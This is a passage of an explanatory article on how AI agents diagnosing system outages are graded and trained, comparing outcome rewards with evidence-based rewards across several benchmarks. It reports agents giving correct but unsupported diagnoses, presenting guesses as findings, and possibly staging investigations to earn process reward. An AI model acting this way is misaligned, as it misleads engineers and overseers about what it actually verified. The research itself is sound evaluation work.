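# Rewarding AI agents for examining the evidence before they name an incident's cause

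## Incident diagnosis as a graded task

Root-cause analysis means finding out which component made a computer system fail, and by what mechanism. In a large online service, an on-call engineer usually does this, starting from an alert or a complaint and searching the system's records for an explanation. Companies now give part of that search to AI agents, which are language models that can query the system and decide what to look at next. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that runs several thousand investigations a month in response to automatic alerts. Comparing or training such agents requires a grader, a program that scores each diagnosis. The simplest grader checks only whether the agent named the right cause, so a correct guess can score as high as an investigation.

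*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 754 failures, describes a case where this happened. The failing system was OnlineBoutique, a demonstration web shop made of 11 small services that call one another over a network. It ran on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster of machines. In case codedefect/69, the agent received a description of the failure, a set of diagnostic tools and a list of the allowed answers. It requested the current alerts, which showed that the p90 latency of the product catalog service (the time within which 90% of requests finish) had risen from 2.13 ms to 4003.98 ms. It also checked the deployment configuration and the status of the service's Pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It searched the error logs and found nothing relevant. The agent then reported an artificial delay in the service's code, which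 was correct because the function that lists products contained a three-second sleep. But the agent had never opened the source file, or even listed the files, although it had a tool for each.

This case illustrates nearly every term needed for grading. The agent read telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself: metrics, logs, traces (records of which service called which), events and configuration states. It could also query source code in the same way, although source code is not telemetry. The jump in latency was a symptom. The root cause was the faulty component together with the mechanism that produced the failure, here the catalog service and the sleep in its code. Each query was a tool call, in which the agent names a tool and its arguments and the environment returns an observation.

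The trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations up to the submitted diagnosis, including whatever the agent wrote about its own progress. The tool record is the part the environment logs. Wang and colleagues write it as a list of pairs, (t₁, o₁), …, (tₙ, oₙ), each a tool call and the observation it returned. An agent can write that it has confirmed a delay in the code even when, as in codedefect/69, the tool record contains no call that could have confirmed it.

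An unsupported correct answer is a correct diagnosis whose trajectory lacks the evidence needed to establish it. Papers also call it a lucky guess or an ungrounded diagnosis. In codedefect/69, the guess had some basis, since slow responses from a service with no logged errors make a delay in the code plausible. However, the allowed answers also included a network delay at the Pod and a busy loop in the code, and either can slow a service without leaving an error in its logs. Reading the source file would have settled the question. Such cases are common, and GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the OnlineBoutique cases.

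### Where the known answer comes from

A grader needs to know the true cause, which is hard to get from real incidents. Ghosh and colleagues point out that written reviews of past incidents often mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, that telemetry expires, and that some incidents are never definitively explained. Benchmark builders therefore often use fault injection, which means breaking a test system on purpose. For code defects such as the one in codedefect/69, Wang and colleagues altered a service's source code, packaged the altered version and deployed it, so they knew the cause before any agent began.

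An injected fault does not always cause a failure, since Kubernetes works around many problems. If an experimenter marks one machine as off limits, for example, the scheduler may place the new Pod on another without any visible failure. In Cloud-OpsBench, an automated loop restores the test system to a clean state, confirms that it works, applies the fault, and checks that the fault is active at its target and that the expected failure has appeared. The builders discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because they never produced stable or diagnosable symptoms. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes a dataset with a much higher loss rate, which kept 1,430 validated cases from 9,152 injections, or about 16%.

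Even a verified fault can look different from one run to the next, because traffic, retries and scheduling vary. Wang and colleagues therefore run the diagnostic tools over the broken system in advance, store the responses (599 per case on average for OnlineBoutique), and replay them to every agent. Two agents that issue the same query get the same data, so any difference between their tool records comes from the queries they chose.

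### What an outcome grader compares

An outcome reward depends only on whether the submitted diagnosis matches the known root cause. In Cloud-OpsBench, a diagnosis counts as correct only if both the component and the fault type match the label. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases and the right fault type in 69%, but got both right in 68%.

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the historical model for this kind of grading. It was built from 335 failures in a telecom database system, a bank and an online market, with over 68 GB of telemetry. The labels came from failure records in a long-running series of public competitions. Three experienced engineers checked whether the telemetry could reveal each labelled cause and dropped the records where it could not. Each question covers a 30-minute window and asks for one or more of the component, the reason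 and the time of onset, which gives seven task types. An answer scores one point if every requested element is correct and zero otherwise. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) restates the rule for onset times, which count as correct within 60 seconds.

OpenRCA lists all possible components and reasons in the prompt so that answers don't lose points for wording. The list also makes guessing easier. Xu and colleagues calculate that a random pick would get the reason right 11.06% of the time, the component 4.92% and the onset time 3.33%. A language model can guess more accurately than this, because a quick look at the symptoms is enough to rule out most of the list.

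One of their worked examples shows how an agent can be marked correct despite a wrong explanation. The question asked which component of the bank system had caused a failure on the night of March 6, 2021. After examining metrics, traces and logs, the agent concluded that a server called Tomcat01 was suffering from network packet loss and possibly from memory leaks. The label gave Tomcat01 as the component and network latency as the reason. The agent had investigated and still got the reason wrong, but the grader marked its answer correct because the question had asked only for the component.

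When OpenRCA appeared, the best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases. By mid-2026 the best published results Gopal and Krishnan found were 47.06% on the telecom system, 40.44% on the bank and 34.46% on the market. When they ran the original OpenRCA agent themselves, it often left some available files unexamined and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. Neither habit lowers the score of an answer that happens to match. OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, labels the causal steps as well as the answer. According to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), it found that 76.0% of agents identified a correct service but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it.

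Outcome graders have also become stricter about the answer. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a leaderboard on which models lost points for naming components other than the true root cause, and the best model scored 47%. This penalty stops an agent from listing every possible cause, but not from naming a single one without checking the evidence.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a benchmark of broken data pipelines, gives an example in which a revenue dashboard reads $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's values. Two agents both name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspected the rates and the payments converted with them, and traced the dependencies between the tables. The other read the dashboard figure and a build log, then guessed. An outcome grader, which checks only the named cause, gives both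 agents full marks.

### Why training reinforces a guess

This inflates scores on a leaderboard, and in training it also changes the agent's behavior. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In a common version, every action in an attempt is reinforced in proportion to R − b, where R is that attempt's reward and b is the average reward over all attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent tries codedefect/69 eight times under an outcome reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts open the source file and answer correctly, two answer correctly without opening it, and four are wrong. The average is 0.5, so R − b is +0.5 for every action in the four correct attempts, including the decision in two of them to stop before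 reading the code. If the designer also subtracts a small penalty for each tool call, to save time or money, a correct guess gets a higher reward than a correct diagnosis that involved reading the file.

### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

Researchers first studied this problem systematically in school mathematics, where a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they call the first comprehensive comparison of outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final answer, and process supervision, which gives feedback on the individual steps. In their simplest outcome method, the model writes 96 solutions to each problem and then trains on the ones that reach the correct answer, including any faulty steps they contain.

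The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. These estimates are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators must flag an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

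However, some of the same results favor outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are separate models that learn to score solutions. When they trained one only on whether final answers were correct, its scores matched human judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the labels it had learned from. Reinforcement learning against such a model, instead of the raw final-answer check, cut the rate of bad reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset, and it would be risky to assume that it carries over to failing servers.

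In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems, and process supervision clearly did better. They used reward models to pick the best of many candidate solutions, but did not go on to train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process-trained reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained one. Process supervision required 800,000 human labels on individual steps, because they saw no simple way to automate judging whether each step was correct and reasonable.

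Whether an incident diagnosis can be trusted depends largely on whether the agent looked at certain data, and a program can check that in a log without an annotator reading the trajectory. For codedefect/69, the program would search the tool record for a call that returned the source file with the sleep in it. This makes it practical to use an evidence reward, which is a process reward that depends on whether the tool record contains the observations needed to establish the root cause.

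The check still depends on human judgment, because somebody has to decide beforehand which facts an agent must observe and which alternatives are acceptable. Wang and colleagues write this hidden statement of the required evidence as a graph for each case. The check also covers less than a judgment of reasoning would, because a log can show that the source file reached the agent but not that the agent used it. An agent under training could learn to open files because opening them is rewarded, a behavior known as staged investigation.

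### What an unsupported correct answer costs

One reason to care how an agent reaches a correct diagnosis is that someone has to repair the system. Wang and colleagues describe another case, on a train-ticket booking system, where a login service could not reach its database because its configuration pointed to port 34001. The agent saw refused connections, confirmed that the address was unreachable, and correctly reported an invalid port. But it never looked up the port on which the database was available, 3306, so an engineer who receives this diagnosis still has to find it. If the database had been down instead, the connections could have failed in the same way, and the engineer would have edited a correct configuration. The benchmark withholds full evidence credit in such cases because its builders hold that in production someone must verify the faulty artifact before changing it.

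The other reason is that the same symptom can recur with a different cause. Ghosh and colleagues describe a recurring incident at Meta in which a model-serving system suddenly rejects requests and its processes keep terminating. The cause might be a failure in an upstream service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible form, and each calls for different evidence and a different fix. The same checks were useful from one incident to the next, but the earlier conclusion could not be relied on. An agent that has learned to jump from symptom to cause repeats earlier conclusions without making those checks, and it will do well for as long as the causes occur in the same proportions as in its training cases.

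A guess can still be useful during an outage if it quickly gives responders a plausible lead, and Ghosh and colleagues give their agent credit for pointing them in a useful direction even when it misses the exact cause. Responders who know that a diagnosis is a guess can test it. But an agent that presents a plausible wrong guess as a finding can send them to the wrong part of the system while the outage continues, whereas they would keep looking if it admitted that it had no answer.

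## How often correct diagnoses lack supporting evidence

Before changing a reward because agents guess, developers should measure how often they guess. They need a benchmark with known causes, a list of the evidence required for each case, and a record of tool use in every run. The grader marks whether each diagnosis is correct and whether the tool record includes all the required evidence, which sorts the runs into four groups. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) gives the reason for the second mark: when a label names only the faulty component, a grader cannot tell whether the agent reasoned from evidence or succeeded through "keyword luck".

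Wang and colleagues published enough figures to fill in all four groups for several of the 11 models they tested on Cloud-OpsBench. Each model had up to 20 steps per case. Evidence counted as complete only if the agent had observed every fact on at least one accepted line of investigation. These are the results for three models on OnlineBoutique, as shares of all cases:

| Model | Correct, evidence complete | Correct, evidence incomplete | Wrong, evidence complete | Wrong, evidence incomplete |
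|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 33% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33% | 9% | 22% | 36% |

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5's unsupported correct answers made up 33.1% of all its cases and 49% of its correct answers. On TrainTicket, the train-ticket booking system, the figures were 29.4% and 43%. The share of all cases is the accuracy an agent would lose if the grader stopped giving credit for unsupported answers. For GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, accuracy would fall from 68% to 35%. The share of correct answers is the chance that a given correct diagnosis lacks evidence, and it can be high even when the share of all cases is low. For example, if an agent solves only 10% of cases, all by guessing, its unsupported correct answers make up 10% of all its cases and 100% of its correct answers.

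Let U be the share of cases with a correct answer but without complete evidence, and W the share with a wrong answer but complete evidence. An agent's accuracy minus its rate of complete evidence equals U − W, because the cases that are both correct and complete cancel out, so those two rates alone are not enough to find U or W. Qwen3.5-27B was correct in 72% of cases and collected complete evidence in 64%, a difference of 8 points, but U was 15.7%. Qwen3-14B collected complete evidence more often than it was correct, and U was still 9.2%.

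Qwen3-14B gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases after it had observed everything it needed, and rewarding it for looking at more data would not help in those cases.

### What the agents had left out

A correct diagnosis can be in the unsupported group because the agent skipped something, or because it took a legitimate route that the people who listed the required evidence did not think of. To find out which was more common, Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 such runs by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B.

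In 73% of these cases, the agent stopped at an informative error log or event without tracing it back to the configuration or resource that produced it. In another 22%, the agent's observations fitted more than one fault, and it chose one without ruling out the others. In the remaining 5%, it established the cause through valid indirect observations that the annotation did not list. Giving full credit for that 5% would raise any model's overall rate of complete evidence by less than two percentage points.

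The login service with the wrong database port, runtime/58 in the benchmark, shows how close the two larger groups can be. The agent's evidence coverage was 0.75 because it never looked up the port the database was available on. It stopped at a strong symptom, the refused connections, and also did not rule out that the database was down.

Other omissions look more forgivable. In case service/38 on OnlineBoutique, the shipping service had no working backends. A Kubernetes Service finds its Pods by matching a label, and the agent saw that this one was set to match `shipping_service`. It correctly reported a mismatch but never looked up the Pods' label, which was `shippingservice`. An experienced engineer might well have suspected the underscore too, although someone would have to read the Pods' label before fixing the mismatch.

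The term "lucky guess" is therefore too strong for what many of these agents did. If the audit's proportions held for GPT-5 alone, about 24% of its OnlineBoutique cases would be correct diagnoses inferred from a strong symptom, and about 7% would be choices among causes that were still plausible. These are rough estimates because the audit pooled three models. Wang and colleagues note that telling log messages often correlate strongly with the fault label, so an agent can score well on the benchmark by stopping at them.

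The audit is limited because the benchmark's builders did it themselves and it covered only 100 runs. With that sample, the true rate of missed routes could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, most of GPT-5's unsupported answers would still come from incomplete investigations.

### Results under a lower bar

Other studies require less evidence for a correct diagnosis to count as supported, and they find smaller shares of unsupported ones. Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer in DataTrace unsupported only when the agent inspected less than half of the accepted evidence path, the chain of tables and other objects that connects the fault to the symptom. They ran seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, twice on each of 64 tasks, for 896 runs. The models named the faulty object in 431 runs (48%). Of those correct answers, 75 were unsupported, which is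 17% of correct answers (18% when averaged across models) and 8% of all runs.

This measure can be wrong in both directions. The grader accepts only one path per task, and Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the halfway mark. Some of the 75 may therefore have been sound. But an agent also gets credit for every object it opens on the path, even if it doesn't use what it finds there.

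In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead require an agent to connect the faulty service to the observed symptom by a propagation path, the route along which the failure spread from one service to the next. They worked out the true path for each of 500 cases by starting from the injected fault and following its effects forward. Averaged over 11 models, agents named at least one true root-cause service in 76.0% of cases and also tied that service to a verified path in 61.5%. Every case in the second group also belongs to the first, so the difference between the figures is the share of cases in which agents named a true service but didn't tie it to a verified path. That share is 14.5% of all cases, or 19% of those in which agents named a true service.

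These figures depend on a generous definition of a correct answer. Some cases have more than one root-cause service, and agents identified the exact set in only 20.7% of cases. Much of the 76.0% success rate therefore comes from answers that miss some root-cause services or include extra ones, regardless of whether evidence supports them.

*Beyond Fault Localization* measures the same gap in more detail. In its 5,000 runs, ten combinations of a model and an agent framework (the software that organizes the model's investigation) each attempted 500 TrainTicket failures. At the end of each run, the agent had to name the root-cause service and draw the propagation path as a graph, with services as nodes and the steps between them as directed edges. Two people had reviewed a reference graph for every failure.

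The study scores the nodes and the edges separately with F1, a measure that penalizes both omissions and false additions:

F1 = 2 × (items in both graphs) / (items in the agent's graph + items in the reference graph)

If the true path has three edges and the agent draws three, two of them correctly, its edge F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. No combination averaged above 0.67, even in the runs where it named the right service. The weakest combination averaged 0.15 in its correct runs. Node F1 in correct runs was higher, reaching 0.83, because it is easier to spot services that behave abnormally than to work out which service disturbed which.

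A low edge F1 is weaker evidence of guessing than a gap in the tool record, because the agent draws the graph from memory at the end without having to check any edge with a query. It might have seen the right data and drawn the path badly, or drawn a plausible path from general knowledge of how a booking system works. The study assesses the investigation more directly with a catalog of eleven process defects, such as never testing a claimed link between two services. On another benchmark, correct runs still had some of these defects, with an average of 0.71 per run compared with 3.29 in incorrect runs.

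### Judging the reasoning or the workflow

Some researchers look for bad diagnostic practice in what the agent wrote. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a University of Waterloo study, tested six open models on 300 faults under various conditions, for 48,000 runs in total. The agents received a prepared list of alerts and could use simple tools to explore a graph of the system. The researchers then used GPT-5 to mark which of 16 reasoning failures appeared in each of 3,073 traces. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's judgments and agreed closely with them.

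The most common failures, on average, were those that left a hypothesis weakly supported. These included inventing evidence, relying on evidence too weak for the claim, and asserting causal links that neither the alerts nor the system graph supported. Other failures were more strongly associated with wrong answers. An agent was at least 45% less likely to be correct when it fixed on one hypothesis too early, picked evidence arbitrarily, repeated itself without progress or ignored contradictory findings.

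Riddell and colleagues found that traces marked with "evidential insufficiency" were more likely to contain a correct answer, which they attribute to how they counted. Every agent had to submit three hypotheses. A trace counted as correct if any of the three was right, and it received the mark if any was poorly supported. An agent that gave one correct, well-supported diagnosis and two poorly supported ones would therefore appear to have been right on weak evidence. To avoid this, a cross-tabulation has to pair each diagnosis with its own evidence.

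An agent may need little exploration to score well. In a workflow that alternates reasoning with tool calls, Qwen 3 4B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, used the tools for exploring the system graph in only 23.4% of its runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. On one of the two test systems, its top-ranked diagnosis was fully correct 27% of the time, almost the same as the 29% for the 32B version. The model had some evidence without using the tools, because the alerts were already in the prompt. But only 1% of the propagation paths it ranked first were possible in the system's graph, compared with 11% for the larger model.

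In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in agents that fix reported software bugs. The usual grader for these agents checks only whether the corrected program passes a set of tests. The researchers examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known good approaches, then scored every other run on how much of the map it covered and how orderly its work was. They called passing runs with low scores "Lucky Passes" and found 122 of them (10.7%).

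Few of those 122 resemble an unsupported diagnosis. In 42, the agent reached a working fix through repeated, poorly organized attempts, and in 41 it made a partial fix that the tests were too weak to reject. Another 5 involved excessive exploration. The closest match is 19 short runs, less than 2% of all passing runs, in which the agent never verified its change. The remaining 15 took an unusual but valid approach, so the score had penalized them for being different. They make up about 12% of the 122, compared with the 5% of missed routes in the Cloud-OpsBench audit, which suggests that a map built from earlier successes is a riskier standard than a list of facts with accepted alternatives.

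### Whether stronger models guess more

Better models do not necessarily rely more on guesses. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 had a much higher share of unsupported answers than Qwen3-14B, a weaker model, but Qwen3.5-27B solved more cases than GPT-5 with less than half its share of unsupported answers.

DataTrace allows a cleaner comparison, because seven models of very different ability attempted the same 64 tasks. Converting the results of Kwok and colleagues into counts out of 128 runs per model gives:

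| Model | Correct answers | Unsupported correct answers | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 13 | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81 | 14 | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 12 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53 | 9 | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 9 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 4 | 16.0% |

The number of correct but unsupported answers grows with accuracy, from 4 for the weakest model to 13 or 14 for the three strongest. Their share of all correct answers stays between 15% and 23%, with no clear trend. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest share, but the counts are too small to conclude that it is more careful. If the runs are treated as independent, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, and Grok 4.5's from 13% to 38%. Smaller open models range from 6% to 63%, but the highest figure comes from a model with only 8 correct answers.

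A correct answer from a stronger model is about as likely to lack supporting evidence as one from a weaker model. Because stronger models give more correct answers, they also give more unsupported correct answers. A team that waits for better models to solve the problem will probably see accuracy rise while its outcome grader rewards a growing number of guesses.

Kwok and colleagues found correct diagnoses without enough supporting evidence in two models from the same family. The fault was a renamed database column whose name appears in the error message. Qwen3.5-9B solved 35% of these cases, and a 35B model of the same generation solved 67%. Neither model inspected enough of the evidence path in any of its correct runs, so the larger model gave correct but unsupported answers nearly twice as often.

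*Beyond Fault Localization* replaced Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same framework, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 90.0%. Sonnet also acted more often on what it had just retrieved, following up at least some of the relevant services in 54.3% of its rounds, against 24.9% for Qwen. But in correct runs, its account of how the failure spread was barely more accurate, with an edge F1 of 0.67 against Qwen's 0.66.

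Models of similar ability can differ widely in how often their passes are lucky. In software repair, Sahoo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 passed the tests in 87.9% of runs and that 0.5% of those passes were lucky. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed in 77.3% of runs, and 18.7% of those passes were lucky. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models, but only 4.1% of its passes were lucky, which may be because it solved mainly the easier tasks.

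The software around the model also affects how often it collects complete evidence. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in five setups with a limit of 50 tool calls. On TrainTicket, a setup that planned the investigation before carrying it out was correct in 62% of cases and collected complete evidence in 50%. OpenCode, a tool built for coding agents, was correct in 63% and collected complete evidence in 71%. It also made more than twice as many tool calls and used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

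More steps do not guarantee more evidence. Under the 20-step limit on OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 averaged 5.6 steps, with almost no repeated queries, and often stopped before the last check. Qwen3-8B averaged 15.8 steps, so a reward for longer investigations would favor it, but it collected complete evidence in only 19% of cases because 45% of its calls exactly repeated earlier ones.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

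The studies define an unsupported answer differently, so their rates of 49%, 19%, 17% and 10.7% don't establish that agents guess most on Cloud-OpsBench and least in software repair. For example, runtime/58 has a coverage of 0.75, which fails the Cloud-OpsBench requirement for complete evidence but would pass a rule like DataTrace's, which requires half. The artificial delay in codedefect/69, where coverage was one third, would fail both. Changing the threshold changes the measured prevalence even if the agents behave the same way.

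The papers also define a correct answer differently. DataTrace requires the faulty object, and Cloud-OpsBench requires both the component and the fault type. For the 76.0% in OpenRCA 2.0, naming one true root-cause service was enough. A looser definition counts more answers as correct when the agent only partly worked them out.

Some studies count over a different set of runs. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on all 335 OpenRCA cases and found that the agent skipped a relevant component or measurement in 63.9% of the 1,675 runs, and in more than 53% of runs for every model. This rate isn't directly comparable with the much lower ones in DataTrace because it covers all runs, not just correct ones. It mostly describes failed investigations, since no model got every requested element right in more than 12.5% of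 cases. Calculating a rate for correct answers alone would require knowing which of the runs with skipped evidence still reached the right answer.

The share of unsupported answers also depends on the mix of faults. All 75 unsupported answers in DataTrace came from tasks with a visible failure, where an error message can reveal the cause. The 105 correct answers on tasks where a value was silently wrong were all supported. The same seven models would have had a lower share of unsupported answers on a benchmark with more silent faults.

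For someone improving an agent, the useful comparison is between two versions of it on the same cases, with the same rule for a correct answer and the same coverage threshold. Reporting all four groups each time shows whether unsupported answers fell because the agent investigated better or only because it made fewer correct diagnoses.

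## Making guesses fail under outcome reward alone

A developer whose agent often guesses can change the reward or change the tasks. Changing the tasks so that guesses fail more often lets the developer keep outcome reward. If agents can reach the right answer only by investigating, a grader that checks just the answer will still reinforce investigation.

There is a good case for trying outcome reward alone first. In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe it as the dominant way to train reasoning by reinforcement learning, though they add that it often propagates flawed reasoning. It takes little annotation work, because whoever injects a fault already knows the label. Specifying the required evidence takes much more. For Cloud-OpsBench, annotators specified an average of three facts per case and about three accepted ways of observing each. Two experienced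 auditors then reviewed every annotation, and a third practitioner settled disagreements. Wang and colleagues revised 9.4% of the annotations as a result.

Outcome reward also lets the agent choose its method. When Kwok and colleagues removed the DataTrace tool that traces dependencies between tables, GPT-5-mini used SQL queries and data samples instead. It solved 50% of 20 runs, versus 35% with the tool. The sample is too small to show that removing the tool helped, but a reward for dependency-tracing calls would have undervalued those runs.

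Finally, outcome reward gives an agent no reason to fake an investigation. A query can raise the reward only by improving the answer, so opening a file just to appear thorough earns nothing, or loses reward if each call carries a small penalty.

### When an investigation scores more than a guess

Let g be the chance that a quick guess is right, v the chance that a diagnosis is right after a full investigation, and c the total penalty for the extra tool calls. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, guessing earns g on average and investigating earns v − c. Investigation therefore earns more only if

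v − g > c

Suppose an agent that reads one error message is right 90% of the time, an agent that investigates is right 95% of the time, and the extra calls reduce its reward by 0.1. Guessing then earns 0.90 on average and investigating earns 0.85, so training reinforces guessing. If the builder changes the tasks so that the guess is right only half the time, investigating earns far more.

Changes that lower g often lower v too. This is a problem because if every attempt at a task fails, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from that task.

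On the TrainTicket faults that Wang and colleagues rated as medium difficulty, GPT-5 was correct in 89% of cases and collected complete evidence in 24%, so in at least 65% it answered correctly without complete evidence. It got no correct answers on the hard faults, which slow the system down while its Pods and services can still look healthy. An outcome reward would mostly have reinforced incomplete investigations on the medium faults, and it would have had no correct answers to reinforce on the hard ones.

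### Removing clues from the task description

The description of a failure can reveal its cause. This would explain why every unsupported correct answer in DataTrace came from a visible failure rather than a silent one. Kwok and colleagues counted 326 correct diagnoses of visible failures, of which 23% were unsupported. Silent failures were harder to diagnose, with 36% of runs correct compared with 54% for visible failures.

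Many of the unsupported correct answers come from one type of fault, renamed columns whose names appear in the error message. In a pilot study, GPT-5 diagnosed every such case correctly with an average evidence coverage of only 0.37, and 92% of its runs were correct but unsupported. Across eight models, the unsupported share of correct answers was 73% for renamed columns, 33% for values replaced with nulls, 6% for incorrect join keys and close to zero for the other faults. A builder may therefore need to rework only a few fault types.

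To test whether the error text was responsible, Kwok and colleagues hid the detailed build and test logs from GPT-5-mini and replaced the precise symptom with a generic category. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15% of runs to zero, and average coverage rose from 0.81 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. With 20 runs in each condition, the number of supported correct answers fell from four to two, which could be chance but may also mean that the agent lacked a starting point for its investigation.

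Low accuracy also slows training. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 43% chance of containing no successes. At a 35% success rate, that chance is about 3%.

A separate control hid the log but kept the precise symptom, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 43% to 42%. This suggests the useful clue was in the symptom description, although the two experiments used different cases and the control did not measure unsupported answers.

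The obvious fix is to rewrite the description. For Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues based each description on the failure they had observed and left out the faulty component and the mechanism. But hiding the evidence is a mistake. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the faulty object's code in renamed-column tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 62.5%, and the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 37.5% to 100%. The agent could still guess from the new column name, which was visible in the schema and in data samples, but it could no longer inspect the code that would have confirmed the cause.

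Rewriting the description doesn't remove clues from the telemetry. Most of the unsupported answers in the Cloud-OpsBench audit came from agents that had stopped at an informative log line or event. Deleting such lines would make the test system less realistic, since engineers do get error messages in real systems. Adding more silent faults is more realistic, but it suits only fairly capable agents. In the DataTrace pilot, GPT-5 solved 78% of silent faults and 83% of visible ones, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini solved none of the silent faults and 26% of the visible ones.

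A builder can estimate how much a description reveals about the cause by giving the model only the description and the list of allowed answers, without any tools. The model's accuracy is a lower estimate of g, because in a real run the model may also look briefly at the alerts before guessing.

Simple scripts are a weaker test. Kwok and colleagues tried several, including one that always blamed the object showing the symptom, and none located the fault in more than 11% of tasks, but these scripts could not interpret an error message as GPT-5 did. A script's success is more informative than its failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* found that simple rules matched or beat leading diagnostic methods on four widely used benchmarks. On the paper's own harder set of validated failures, the diagnostic methods' first choice was correct 21%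 of the time on average, and the best method's was correct 37% of the time.

### Asking for a more specific answer

Each additional field in the answer makes a guess more likely to fail. In OpenRCA, a random guess at the reason alone is right about one time in nine. If the guesses were independent, the reason, component and onset time would all be right only about once in 5,500 attempts.

A language model's guesses about different fields are correlated, because a single clue can reveal several of them. The error message for a renamed column shows both the kind of fault and where to look. Requiring extra fields in the answer helps most when the clue does not reveal them. For null values in DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues found that models named the right kind of fault 93.1% of the time but the right object only 5.8% of the time. A grader that checked only the kind of fault would have marked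 nearly all of those diagnoses correct.

Grading the onset time also helps, because an agent can't infer when a particular failure began from general knowledge of how systems fail. Gopal and Krishnan found no other public benchmark that grades component, reason and onset time without telling the agent when the fault was injected.

Another option is to ask for a value that the agent can learn only by looking. For the login service with the wrong database port, the agent could have to give the correct port. For the slow product catalog, it could have to name the function that contains the delay and say how long the delay lasts.

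The value must also be hard to guess. The correct database port was 3306, the default for MySQL, so an agent could supply it without checking. The catalog delay is a better choice because the alert showed a latency of about four seconds, while the code contained a three-second sleep. An agent that guessed from the alert would probably have answered four seconds. A builder who injects the faults can choose unusual values, such as a nonstandard port.

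A propagation path is harder to guess than a component, but it is also harder to get right after a real investigation. In OpenRCA 2.0, agents tied a true root-cause service to a verified path less often than they named one, and Fang and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the answers gave the exact set of true root-cause services. If a grader gave credit only for the exact set, many partly successful investigations would score zero, just like a bad guess. The grader would also have to accept different wordings and equivalent paths, so outcome reward would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

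### Why grading the repair does not solve it

Many repairs work without a diagnosis, so a system's recovery doesn't show that the agent found the cause. Kwok and colleagues applied standard patches to broken DataTrace pipelines without investigating anything, removing duplicate rows or filling in missing values. The patches restored the expected output in 50.9% of the 53 tasks whose faults the repair check could detect, but located the faulty object in only 5.7%.

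The check compared row counts and sums with those of the healthy pipeline, and it missed the fault completely in another 11 tasks. On a separate set of 43 tasks, an agent that did nothing passed the repair check 56% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5, mainly because many of the pipelines absorbed the injected fault.

Cloud services have the same weakness. Restarting a program with a memory leak makes it work again until its memory fills up. Stricter checks, such as running the repaired system longer, would catch some of these patches, but a patch that reliably hides the symptom will pass any test that measures only the symptom.

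### Pairing cases with the same symptom

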